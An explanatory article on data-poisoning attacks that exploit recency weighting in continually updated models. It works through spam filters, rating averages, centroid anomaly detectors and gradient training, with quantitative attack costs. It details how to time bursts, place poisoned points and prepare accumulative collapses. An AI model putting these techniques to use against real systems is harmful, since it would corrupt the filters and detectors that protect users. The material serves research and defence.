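# Poisoning attacks that exploit recency weighting in continually updated models

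## Models that keep learning, and how their training data can be poisoned

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Many models in daily use continue to be trained after release. The operators of spam filters, fraud detectors, recommender systems and some language models keep updating them on new data for months or years. They want the model to keep up with a changing world, so they usually let newer data influence it more than older data, a practice called recency weighting.

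Recency weighting gives the latest data the most influence, which raises the question of whether someone can control a model by supplying that data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) surveyed attacks on learning systems and stated the more general worry that the adaptability that makes machine learning useful for computer security is also a vulnerability. Much of the evidence on poisoning does not address the narrower question of whether recency weighting adds to the ordinary risk of learning from strangers.

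### Why a spam filter needs fresh data

A spam filter scores each message by the features it shares with past spam and past legitimate mail. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, took one recipient's archive of spam from 2002 and tracked how often particular words appeared each week. Some, such as "free" and "click", came and went all year, while others surged once and faded. Before the "Nigerian money" scam, in which the sender asks for help moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank, words like "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak signs of spam. In April 2003 a flood of messages advertised playing cards of "Iraq's Most Wanted", but the campaign soon died down and few of its distinctive terms kept much predictive power. Spammers also change their wording to get past current filters.

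Concept drift is a real change over time in the patterns that a model is meant to learn. In a spam filter, let x be the features of a message and y its correct label. The joint probability P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how common such messages are, and P(y|x), how likely a message with those features is to be spam. Drift can change either factor. P(x) changes when messages start to mention a new product for sale, and P(y|x) changes when a word that used to be innocuous becomes a sign of spam. False labels in the training data also misrepresent P(y|x).

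A model responds more slowly to such a change when old data keeps its full weight. Suppose a filter scores each word by the share of past messages containing it that turned out to be spam. Over several years, one word has appeared in 1,000 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages, so its score is about 1%. Then scammers start using the word, and in one week it appears in 500 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. Computed over the whole archive, the score rises only to 510 out of 1,530, or a third, so the word still counts as more likely legitimate than spam. Computed over the last week alone, the score is 96%. Neither calculation depends on who sent the 500 messages or why. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) describes the same behaviour in general terms: without explicit forgetting, a model adapts only as new data dilutes the old, which suits gradual change better than sudden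 change.

A model that isn't updated can perform much worse on newer data. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained a detector of phishing links (web addresses that lure people into giving up passwords or other private data) on data from 2016. It caught 86.3% of the phishing links when tested on the 2016 data and 56.9% when tested on data from 2024. The decline was not steady, with 56.2% for 2019 and 65.9% for 2021, and the datasets came from several repositories, so differences in collection probably explain part of the gap. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that malicious software classifiers retrained periodically did much better on average than those trained once.

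Both comparisons set an updated or fresh model against a frozen one, so they don't show whether old data harms a model that also gets new data. The answer varies by field. In *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009), a scheme for predicting the sources of network attacks worked best with five or six days of training data and got worse with more. But in *Thresholding for Top-k Recommendation with Temporal Dynamics* (2015), a recommender kept improving as its training period grew from one month to 15. The operator of a system like that recommender can keep old data without losing accuracy, but the operator of one like the attack predictor has to give up accuracy to get a longer memory. For the latter, no longer favouring recent data is not much of an answer to the security problem.

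### Where the recency comes from

Recency enters a model by three routes, and an operator may have deliberately chosen only one of them.

The most visible way to favor recent data is an explicit rule. A sliding window trains the model on a fixed number or period of the most recent observations and discards everything older; *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) contrasts it with full-history retraining, which uses all the data available so far. Another rule keeps old observations but steadily reduces their weight. Engineers often express the rate as a half-life, the time or number of new observations after which an observation counts half as much. Woźniak and Klonowski (2026), in *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, argue that learning from a changing stream requires both adapting rapidly and forgetting outdated information. Because retraining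 from scratch every time the window moves takes a lot of computation, they remove the influence of the expired samples from the existing model and then update it with the new ones.

Training can also overwrite old knowledge without any such rule. *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a "warm start", in which engineers begin from the previous model's weights and train only on the newest batch. This saves a great deal of computation, but the resulting model may forget what it learned from earlier batches. In neural networks, the severe form of this is called catastrophic forgetting. How fast the old data's influence fades depends on the size of the training steps, the number of passes over the new batch and how much the new examples conflict with the old ones, rather than on a chosen half-life. Even so, *Retraining A Graph-based Recommender with Interests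 Disentanglement* (2023) found that fine-tuning on new data gave better recommendations than full retraining under most settings.

A release schedule can also favor recent data. A developer ships a version, gathers feedback on it, trains the next version on that feedback alone, and repeats. Items within a batch may count equally, but data from before the cut-off affects the new version only through the model's existing weights. The cycle may take months or, at the coding-tool company Cursor, about five hours. Some operators retrain on a fixed timetable, while others wait for a drift detector, which signals when incoming data starts to differ from the training data. With a fixed timetable, an attacker can aim for a known date. With a drift detector, the attacker's own burst of poisoned data might trigger the update the attacker wants, though this is an inference from how such detectors work,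 not an experimental result.

A single system can combine all of these. It may also favour new items, as when a news feed ranks a post higher because it was posted an hour ago. This is different from recency weighting, which depends on the age of the training data. Someone can exploit a preference for new items by reposting, and the model's weights need not change.

### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can do

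Data poisoning means supplying or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Planting text in a prompt, a search result or an assistant's stored notes is a different attack, because it changes the model's input without changing what the model has learned.

According to Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Gmail uses machine learning powered by user feedback to adapt quickly to new spam tactics, but spammers can give feedback too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, which describes Google's work against abuse, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as "not spam", and counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not report how far any of them moved the filter. The attempts are good evidence that people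 try this attack on a live system, but they don't show whether recency weighting helped.

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates general damage, which degrades the model on all inputs, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen ones. A third aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In an early demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the images' labels, and the trained classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. A backdoor attack therefore requires some control over inputs after training as well as over the training data. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal general damage, but NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

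Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested general and targeted attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from word counts. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, to keep up with changes in the mail. Their general attack sent messages full of ordinary vocabulary. These were correctly labelled as spam in training, so the filter learned to count ordinary words as evidence of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, it misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it. The percentage understates the amount of text the attack needed, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack text contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. The targeted attack aimed at one expected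 email, such as a competitor's bid. When the attacker could guess 30% of the email's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages. The experiments did not vary when the poison arrived or how much weight old mail carried, so they do not show how recency affects the attacks.

An attack also depends on what the attacker can add, what they know and whether they can choose when to act. The senders in the SpamBayes experiments could write any message body but not the headers, and everything they sent was used in training as spam. The Gmail attackers, by contrast, could attach false labels to messages. A "white-box" attacker knows the model, its training data and its settings, while a "black-box" attacker can at most submit inputs and watch the results. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the entire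 data stream in order, the training method and any defences, and who can alter a limited number of examples anywhere in the stream. Hardly any real attacker has that much knowledge and control, but the assumption is useful for finding the worst case. Wang and Chaudhuri also found that the latest examples are not always the most damaging, since the worst ones were sometimes at the end of the stream and sometimes at the beginning, depending on the attacker's goal and on how the training steps shrank over time.

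Attackers vary in how much control they have over timing. An attacker with a set of user accounts can choose the day, and even the hour, to submit feedback, while one who puts up a web page and waits for a developer to collect it has much less control. Some systems are vulnerable because they have to be retrained to follow drift. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from normal operation because the sensor readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during the retraining period can train the detector to accept them, so that it later misses the real attack.

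### All at once, or a little at a time

A burst attack concentrates the poisoning in a short period, while a slow attack spreads it thinly over a long one. The choice between them depends on the model's memory. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 genuine messages a week and an attacker can send 5,200 poisoned messages a year. If the attacker spreads them evenly, they come to 100 a week, or about 1% of the data in a training window of any length. If the attacker sends them all in one week, they make up 34% of that week's data but still only about 1% of the year's.

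Timing therefore makes no difference to the attacker's share of the data for a model trained on the whole year, but it raises the share from 1% to 34% for a model trained on the last week. A week later, the window has moved on and the share is zero, while the slow attacker still has 1%. The attacker's control over the output also depends on the model and on what the poisoned messages contain.

A burst is also riskier for the attacker, because a 52% jump in a week's mail is much easier to spot than a 1% rise. A burst may be enough to cause general damage for an afternoon or one wrong answer on a known date. But a backdoor meant for use months later has to survive every update in between, or the attacker has to keep adding poisoned data to maintain it.

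An attacker can also weaken a model gradually and then make its accuracy drop suddenly. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on an image classifier in a simulation of federated learning, where many devices send updates to a shared model. Without preparation, a single poisoned batch cut the classifier's accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. In the other version, the attacker first used 1,000 updates to make the model fragile while keeping its accuracy near normal, at 82.09%. One more update, on a batch of clean data, then cut accuracy to 27.66%. Monitoring accuracy alone would have revealed almost nothing before the collapse.

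The attacker in that simulation could see the model's state and directly alter its updates, which is far more than a spammer with a "not spam" button can do. When Pang and colleagues allowed only small changes to the training images, the largest single-step drops were about 12 percentage points. They varied the preparation but did not test the learner's rate of forgetting, so their result is about timing. It shows that a quiet build-up can make the final burst much more damaging than the same burst alone.

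## How forgetting old data lowers the cost of moving an average

In a sliding window, an attacker's influence depends on how many of the observations are fake. Many systems instead reduce the weight of old observations gradually. The simplest of these keep a weighted average, and a little algebra shows how many fake observations it takes to move the average, how far it moves and how long the effect lasts.

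### The weight of the newest observations

An exponentially weighted average gives the newest observation a weight of 1, the one before it a weight of λ, the one before that λ², and so on. The decay factor λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 means a long memory. The operator doesn't need to store the old observations, because each new value x updates the average directly:

new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × x

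To find how much the last m observations count, add up their weights and divide by the total. Over a long history the total is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − λ). The weights of the last m observations add up to (1 − λ^m)/(1 − λ). Dividing the second by the first gives:

share of the last m observations = 1 − λ^m

The older data holds the remaining λ^m of the weight. If the half-life is h observations, then λ^h = 1/2, and the share of the last m becomes 1 − 2^(−m/h). The last h observations therefore hold half the weight and the last 2h hold three quarters, however many observations came before them.

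Suppose the average is μ and an attacker supplies m observations in a row, all with the value a. The new average is λ^m × μ + (1 − λ^m) × a, so the attack closes a fraction 1 − λ^m of the gap between μ and a. Closing half the gap takes h fake observations. If the average instead gives equal weight to n past observations, the attack closes m/(n + m) of the gap, and closing half of it takes n fake observations.

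When all observations have equal weight, the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs to move the average grows with every honest observation in the archive. If older observations lose weight over time, this growth nearly stops once the archive is several half-lives long, and the amount needed then depends almost entirely on the half-life.

### Decay by count and decay by the clock

The formula above measures age by counting arrivals, so each new observation makes all the earlier ones one step older. A fake observation therefore adds weight on the attacker's side and also ages the honest data, which lowers its weight. An attacker who can send enough fake observations can remove almost all of the honest data's influence in an afternoon.

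Other systems measure age by the clock. A rating might lose half its weight every seven days, however many other ratings arrive. Fakes can still dilute the honest data, but they don't make it lose weight any faster. If the honest data has a total weight of W and the attacker adds m fresh fakes, the fakes' share of the total weight is m/(m + W). When r honest observations arrive each day and the daily decay factor is λ, W settles at r/(1 − λ). The fakes' share therefore depends on how the attacker's volume compares with the recent honest volume.

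Decay by count and decay by the clock give nearly the same results in ordinary traffic. At 100 ratings a day, a half-life of seven days equals a half-life of 700 ratings, and W is about 1,061. A burst of 300 fakes takes about 26% of the weight under decay by count and 22% under decay by the clock. The difference is larger for a burst of 3,000, which takes 95% by count and 74% by the clock. To hold 90% of the weight, an attacker needs about 2,300 fakes under decay by count and about 9,500 under decay by the clock. With an equal-weight average over 10,000 past ratings, the attacker would need 90,000.

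Decay by the clock is more vulnerable in quiet periods. If honest ratings have settled at 10 a day, W is only about 106, and the same 300 fakes take 74% of the weight. Under decay by count they would still take 26%, because the average reaches further back in time when traffic is thin. Judging by the formulas, an attacker would do best to flood a system that decays by count, and to target a neglected item or a slow hour on one that decays by the clock.

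### Three hundred one-star ratings

An invented example shows how far a burst of ratings can move an average and how quickly the effect fades. A product has received 100 ratings a day for 100 days, and these 10,000 ratings average 4.5 stars. On the last day, an attacker also submits 300 one-star ratings.

Suppose the site uses a seven-day half-life measured by the clock. The daily decay factor is 2^(−1/7), or about 0.906, so the 10,000 honest ratings have a combined weight of about 1,061. The 300 fakes are all new, so their combined weight is 300. Their share is 300/1,361, or about 22%, and the average falls by 22% of the 3.5-star gap, to about 3.7. With equal weights, the fakes' share would be 300/10,300, or about 3%, and the average would fall only to 4.4.

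Honest ratings then keep arriving at 100 a day, still averaging 4.5:

| Days after the burst | Fakes' share, seven-day half-life | Average | Fakes' share, equal weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0% | 3.73 | 2.9% | 4.40 |
| 7 | 12.4% | 4.07 | 2.7% | 4.40 |
| 14 | 6.6% | 4.27 | 2.6% | 4.41 |
| 28 | 1.7% | 4.44 | 2.3% | 4.42 |
| 56 | 0.1% | 4.50 | 1.9% | 4.43 |

Recency weighting made the initial damage more than seven times as large, but it also made the recovery much faster. From day 25 on, the weighted average is closer to the truth than the equal-weight average, which the attack will continue to skew slightly for years.

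Whether that exchange helps the attacker depends on when they need the result. Someone who wants to sink a competitor's product during a holiday sale cares about the first few days, not day 56. The weighted average also takes a while to have the lower total error. The daily errors of the equal-weight average take between four and five months to add up to the weighted average's eventual total.

The average recovers only as honest ratings arrive after the burst. Without new ratings, the old honest ratings and the fakes lose weight at the same rate, so the average stays at 3.7. An attack on an item that few people rate could therefore last much longer than the half-life suggests.

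An attacker who wants to keep the average at 3.7 has to keep sending fakes. With the seven-day half-life, the fakes lose about 9.4% of their weight each day, and it takes about 28 new ones a day to replace that weight. With equal weights, reaching 3.7 takes about 2,800 fakes, and staying there also takes 28 a day, to offset the 100 honest ratings that arrive daily. Recency weighting therefore greatly reduces the number of fakes needed to lower the average, but not the number needed each day to keep it there.

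All of this applies to averages. In neural networks, some backdoors outlast a good deal of later training.

### Moving the centre of an anomaly detector

The rating site accepts any rating from one to five stars, but many security systems don't train on data that looks too unusual. An attacker then has to move the model in steps small enough for the system to accept. Researchers have studied the effect of forgetting most precisely in this setting.

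An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits the first analysis of how to poison a simple detector to Nelson's work in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph (2006). The analysis grew out of a detector Nelson had helped to build, which watched outgoing email for signs that a virus had infected the sender's computer. Nelson (2010) recalls in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that the designers never considered that someone might contaminate its training data.

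The simplified detector represents each message or network request as a point in space, with one coordinate for each measured feature. It takes the average of its n training points as the centre c and draws a ball of fixed radius r around it. The detector treats a new point inside the ball as normal and adds it to the training data. It treats a point outside the ball as an anomaly and doesn't learn from it.

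The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point A that lies outside the ball, and so sends harmless-looking points that drag the centre towards A until the ball covers it. Nelson and Joseph assumed a strong attacker, who knows the detector's exact state and supplies all the data once the attack begins, but cannot change the points already stored. The attacker's best move is then to place each new point on the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to A, because the detector would reject a point further out and a point closer in would move the centre less.

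Let D be the distance the centre has moved, in radii. A target six radii from the original centre requires D = 5, because the ball covers the last radius.

Suppose first that the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted. When it holds N points and accepts one more at a distance r from the centre, the centre moves by r/(N + 1). The detector starts with n points, so the first attack point moves it by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points:

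D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)

This sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x from n to n + i, which gives the bound:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Each attack point makes the next one less effective because it adds to the number of points being averaged. Solving for the number of attack points, i, gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), so the number needed grows exponentially with the distance D.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, asked what happens when the detector's memory has a fixed size. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new point replaces one point's worth of the average, so the total stays at n. Every attack point then moves the centre by r/n, and the thousandth has as much effect as the first:

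D = i/n

The attacker now needs only nD points. For a detector that starts with 1,000 training points, the two formulas give:

| Distance to move the centre, in radii | Attack points if the detector keeps everything (at least) | Attack points with a fixed memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

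Forgetting old data cuts the number of poisoned points an attacker needs by a factor of 29 when the average must move five radii, but makes almost no difference when it must move a tenth of a radius. Without forgetting, that number grows exponentially with distance; with forgetting, it grows linearly. The difference matters only when the point the attacker wants accepted lies well outside the detector's normal region.

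The number of attack points needed also depends on how many times the detector retrains. The formulas above assume that it updates after every point, but many systems collect data and retrain in batches. Nelson showed that dividing the attack points optimally among a limited number of retrainings is the same problem as stacking blocks to reach as far as possible over the edge of a cliff. The best attack enlarges the whole data set by the same factor before each retraining. With T retrainings and unlimited memory, the attack takes at least n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1] points.

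For n = 1,000 and D = 5, that comes to about 168,000 points over 100 retrainings. Over 10 retrainings it comes to more than a million, because the attacker has to double the data set each time to move the centre half a radius. With five retrainings the attack is impossible, because every accepted point lies within one radius of the current centre and the detector keeps all its old data, which always holds the centre back a little.

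A fixed memory removes most of that penalty. If an attacker can fill the whole window with points on the edge of the ball before each retraining, each retraining moves the centre by a full radius. Moving it five radii then takes five retrainings and 5,000 points.

The detector also differs from the rating site in how it recovers. A product's average rating can't fall below one star, and later honest ratings pull it back up. The detector's ball moves with its centre, so the attacker can keep moving it indefinitely. Once the centre has moved by more than two radii, the new ball no longer overlaps the old one, and the detector rejects all the traffic it used to accept. It doesn't learn from what it rejects, so neither honest data nor forgetting can bring it back. In practice, the false alarms would probably lead someone to reset it.

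The assumption that the attacker supplies all the data also strongly favours the attacker. Nelson called it unrealistic, and Kloft and Laskov showed that the centre can move only a limited distance if the attacker's share of the traffic stays below a cap.

### Four ways to discard a point

A detector with a fixed-size memory has to drop something whenever it accepts a new point. Kloft and Laskov compared four rules for choosing what to drop: the average, a random point, the oldest point, or the point nearest to the new one.

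The "average-out" rule gives exactly D = i/n. The detector subtracts a copy of the current centre, as if discarding a point that lay exactly there, and adds the new point, so it only has to store the centre. The update is c' = (1 − 1/n)c + x/n, which is the exponentially weighted average from the beginning of this section with λ = 1 − 1/n. The linear result therefore applies to exponential recency weighting. For n = 1,000, the half-life is about 693 observations.

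The "random-out" rule discards a stored point at random. The outcome varies from run to run, but the expected displacement is again i/n. The rule ignores the age of the points, but recent points are still more likely to remain because older ones have had more chances to be dropped. A point survives k further arrivals with probability (1 − 1/n)^k, the same exponential form as before. An operator could therefore build a recency-weighted system without intending to.

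The "oldest-out" rule is the ordinary sliding window. Kloft and Laskov gave no separate formula for it, and argued that it resembles average-out because the attacker knows in advance which point will be removed. Working through the update suggests that it is worse for the defender than average-out. As the attack proceeds, the oldest points lie increasingly far behind the moving centre, so discarding one of them moves the centre more than discarding a typical point would. After 1,000 attack points on a window of 1,000, the centre has moved about 1.7 radii, compared with 1 under average-out. It reaches five radii after about 2,700 points, compared with 5,000. These figures assume that the honest points in the window average out to the original centre and are in no particular order.

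The "nearest-out" rule looks the most promising. When a new point arrives, the detector discards the stored point closest to it, which should preserve the variety of the old data. An attacker who crowds points into one region would mostly replace their own. Each stored point has a cell around it containing every location closer to it than to any other stored point. To replace a particular point, the attacker has to place a new one inside its cell, and the best place is usually a far corner in the direction of the target.

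No simple formula describes how fast this attack moves the centre, so Kloft and Laskov simulated it. They drew 100 random training points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, set the radius so that the detector would reject about 0.1% of normal points, and added 500 attack points, each chosen to move the centre as far as possible in one step. They averaged the results over 10 runs. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case, so the number of attack points needed still grew in proportion to the distance moved.

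With only a few dimensions, the nearest-out detector moved about as little as one that kept all its data, but with many dimensions it moved even faster than the average-out detector. The cells are larger in high-dimensional space, so an attack point can land far from the point it replaces. Security data often has many features, so the low-dimensional result often won't apply to it.

### The attack on real web traffic

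Kloft and Laskov also tested the nearest-out detector on real requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They trained it on 250 normal requests, then tried to make it accept one exploit from each of 20 classes by generating poisoned requests until it did. Each exploit required fewer than 90 poisoned requests, at most 35% of the number of training requests, and some required none.

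The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts. Kloft and Laskov attributed the shortfall to approximations, which they had to make because a point in the detector's feature space doesn't always correspond to a valid request.

The experiment confirms that the attack works on real data, but it shows very little about the effect of forgetting. At a ratio of 35%, the formula for a fixed memory allows a displacement of 0.35 radii, and the bound for a detector that keeps everything allows 0.30. Kloft and Laskov noted that the latter bound is almost a straight line over this range. The exploits were so close to normal traffic that keeping all the data would have offered hardly any extra protection. The much larger differences at distances of five or ten radii come from the formulas and the simulation, because the web test didn't cover those distances.

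Later research doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from giving recent data more weight. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that the main studies of poisoning in industrial anomaly detectors concentrated on models that adapt online, and don't fully describe what happens when contaminated data enters an ordinary offline training set. This focus shows that researchers regard continual updating as the likely route for poisoning.

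### What a longer memory costs

Keeping all the old data would make the distant attacks impractical, but Nelson acknowledged that a detector with "no aging of data" becomes less able to follow ordinary changes as the data accumulates. Kloft and Laskov objected more strongly that memorising every point defeats the main purpose of a model that learns online.

Whatever makes an average follow honest buyers quickly also makes it follow fake ones quickly, because the same formula gives the share of fresh data and the attacker's share. Suppose the product in the ratings example really gets worse, and new buyers start giving it an average of 2.5 stars instead of 4.5. With the seven-day half-life, the displayed average covers half of that change in about a week. With equal weights and 10,000 old ratings, it takes 100 days to cover half of it.

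An operator can choose an intermediate rate of forgetting. A half-life of 30 days would reduce the fakes' share on the day of the burst from 22% to about 7%, and the average would fall to about 4.25 instead of 3.7. But the average would then need about four weeks to cover half of a real change. For the anomaly detector, Kloft and Laskov suggested a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles the number of attack points needed, but that number still grows only linearly with the displacement. For a displacement of five radii to require as many attack points as it does against a detector that starts with 1,000 points and never forgets, the window would have to hold about 29,500 points. If normal behaviour changes every few thousand observations, most of the data in that window would be out of date.

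An attack's effect depends on how the weights decline with age, as well as on how long the memory is. *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (Hentschel et al., 2019) proposes retraining models on a sample in which older items are less likely to appear. Unlike a sliding window, such a sample keeps some old data, which the paper argues makes a model more robust to temporary fluctuations. The argument wasn't about attackers, but a burst of fake data is also a temporary fluctuation, and comparing two averages gives a rough idea of the benefit. After 1,000 consecutive fakes, a sliding window of 1,000 contains no honest data, while an exponentially weighted average with the same total weight still gives 37% to the honest past. The advantage eventually reverses after the attack stops. After 1,000 honest observations, the window contains no fakes, but they still hold 23%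 of the weight in the exponential average.

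## Why the order of arrival matters in gradient training

Most modern models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each example or small batch. An example's remaining influence depends on everything the model has learned since, and unlike in a weighted average, no formula gives its exact weight. An attacker with only a few poisoned examples has to work out where in the stream they will do the most damage, which is not always at the end.

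### How an example's influence fades

A linear classifier gives each feature of an input a weight, adds up the weighted features and picks one of two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. Let w be the list of weights. Online gradient descent trains the classifier on one labelled example at a time. It measures the error on that example with a loss function, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient, g) and moves w the opposite way. The step size η sets how far. Most learners also have a regulariser, a penalty on large weights that stops the model from relying too heavily on a few features. With the usual squared penalty, one update is:

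new w = w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Here λ is the strength of the regulariser, not the decay factor of an average. Each update multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ and adds a contribution from the newest example. Every later update multiplies that contribution by the same factor, so it shrinks as old observations do in an exponentially weighted average.

Wang and Chaudhuri used λ = 0.4 and, for three of their four datasets, a constant step size of 0.005, so each update multiplies the influence of earlier examples by 0.998. In a stream of 400 examples, the first keeps 0.998^399, or about 45%, of the last one's influence, and the half-life is about 346 updates. For the fourth dataset they doubled the step size, which cuts the half-life to 173 updates and leaves the first example with about 20%. An operator who raises the step size to speed up learning therefore also shortens the model's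 memory, perhaps unintentionally.

Many learners reduce the step size as training goes on, to let the model settle. Early examples then get larger steps, which can outweigh the extra shrinkage they go through. Applying the same formula to the three schedules that Wang and Chaudhuri tested gives very different results for a stream of 400:

| Step size at update t | First step | Last step | Share of the first contribution left at the end | First example's influence relative to the last |
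|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005 | 0.005 | 45% | 0.45 times |
| Slowly falling, 0.1/√t | 0.1 | 0.005 | 22% | 4.4 times |
| Fast-falling, 0.25/t | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 57% | about 230 times |

If the step size were exactly 1/(λt), or 2.5/t in this case, the shrinkage would cancel the effect of the larger early steps, and every example would have the same influence, as in an ordinary average. The fast-falling schedule uses a tenth of that step size, so the shrinkage is far too weak to offset the larger early steps. Under the slowly falling schedule, only about the first fifty examples have more influence than the last one.

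These figures cover only the regulariser and leave out the curvature of the data loss, which measures how the gradient changes as the model's weights change. If an early poisoned example pushes the classifier in the wrong direction, later clean examples produce larger errors and gradients, which push it back. In logistic regression, the method Wang and Chaudhuri used, an example with feature vector x shrinks earlier changes along the direction of x by a fraction of up to η|x|²/4. With 50 features between −1 and 1, that can reach 12.5η, compared with 0.4η from the regulariser. The data can therefore erase an early push much faster than the figures in the table imply, but only in directions that later examples cover.

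### Where the best attack strikes

The experiments include both effects. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knew the whole stream in advance and wanted the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible. The attacker had to keep every altered feature between −1 and 1, so it could not wreck the model with one enormous value.

They distinguished two versions of that goal. In the "semi-online" version, an operator trains on the whole stream and uses only the final model, so the attacker cares only about that model's errors. In the "fully-online" version, the model is in use the whole time, like a tool that keeps predicting stock prices, and the attacker wants to maximise the total error across all the intermediate models.

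The attacker chooses what to alter by calculating how a small change to one example would affect, through every later update, the models the attacker wants to corrupt. Trying every possible set of positions would take far too long, so the paper tests three shortcuts. The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the greatest effect. The Interval attack looks for the best run of consecutive examples, which makes it a burst attack. The Teach-and-Reinforce attack spends part of its budget on the first examples and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream.

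Wang and Chaudhuri ran these attacks on four two-class problems:

- artificial points drawn from two bell-shaped clusters
- handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images
- pictures of sandals and boots from Fashion-MNIST
- spam and legitimate email from a public collection called Spambase

Each stream had 400 examples. The classifier started from weights trained on separate clean data and scored above 90% when nobody tampered with the stream. The baselines were an attacker who ignored the order of the data and one who only flipped labels.

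The best of the three attacks did more damage than either comparison attack, and all three were highly effective except on the artificial points. Incremental and Interval generally did best when only the final model counted, and Teach-and-Reinforce when every model did. The first two attacks were free to choose where to strike, and their choices depended on both the goal and the step size:

| Step size | Only the final model counts | Every intermediate model counts |
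|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out in some Incremental attacks |
| Slowly falling | End | Start, or spread out in some Incremental attacks |
| Fast-falling | Start | Start |

The slowly falling schedule shows how much the curvature matters. The regulariser alone would give the first example more than four times the influence of the last, yet the attacks on the final model targeted the end of the sequence. This is probably because hundreds of clean examples could correct an early poisoned update but not a late one.

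The move towards the start in the right-hand column happens because an altered example can't affect models that came before it. With the constant step size, and again counting only the regulariser, the first example's effects on all the later models add up to about 275 times its immediate effect, while the last example affects only one model. But this advantage comes from stopping at 400 examples. In a stream that never ended, every example's effects would eventually add up to the same total, 500 times its immediate effect. For a model that stays in service for years, the result is therefore weak evidence that an attacker should attack early, though it does show that an attacker who wants lasting damage has no reason to wait.

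The most recent data is therefore the best target if the learner is still taking large steps and the attacker cares about the model at one known moment. The first condition holds for most continually updated models, because a learner whose steps shrink toward zero can't follow concept drift. By the 10,000th update, the fast-falling step size would be 200 times smaller than the constant one. The second condition holds for an attacker who wants a wrong answer on a particular day, but not for one who profits from every day of errors.

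Giving recent data less influence does not make a learner safe. All three attacks worked better against the fast-falling learning-rate schedule than against the other two. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested that this was because the model depended heavily on a few early examples. They recommended methods in which no single model relies on a few points, such as averaging successive versions. On this view, concentrating influence on a few examples anywhere in the stream makes a learner vulnerable, and recency weighting is one way of doing so.

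Unlike the SpamBayes experiments, this study varied the influence of recent data. But it doesn't isolate the effect, because the schedules also differ in their largest step size, which is 0.25 in one and 0.005 in another.

### A quiet build-up before the burst

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker has to alter examples that do damage by themselves. Pang and colleagues instead made a model so fragile that a single further update cut its accuracy to 27.66%. The mechanism depends on how a single training step affects the rest of what the model knows. If the model takes a step of size η on a new batch, its loss on separate test images changes by roughly:

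change in test loss ≈ −η × (test gradient · batch gradient)

The dot product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. They normally do, because what helps a model recognise one batch of images tends to help with others, so training on a batch normally lowers the test loss. The attacker gradually moves the model to a point where the product is strongly negative for one coming batch, the trigger batch. Training on that batch then makes the model worse at everything else. Each preparatory update balances staying close to normal training, which keeps accuracy up, against making the product more negative.

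Pang and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It first had 40 clean passes through the data, or 20,000 updates. The 1,000 preparatory updates added two more passes, less than 5% of all the training. In another set of runs, the researchers varied the length of the preparation:

| Preparatory updates | Accuracy after a clean trigger batch | Accuracy after a poisoned trigger batch |
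|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.12% | 68.68% |
| 200 | 63.02% | 34.36% |
| 500 | 41.71% | 15.59% |

A clean batch was still harmless after fifty updates, but the damage it caused grew quickly with further updates. When a clean batch triggers the collapse, an operator who inspects the most recent batch will find nothing wrong with it, because the poison came earlier.

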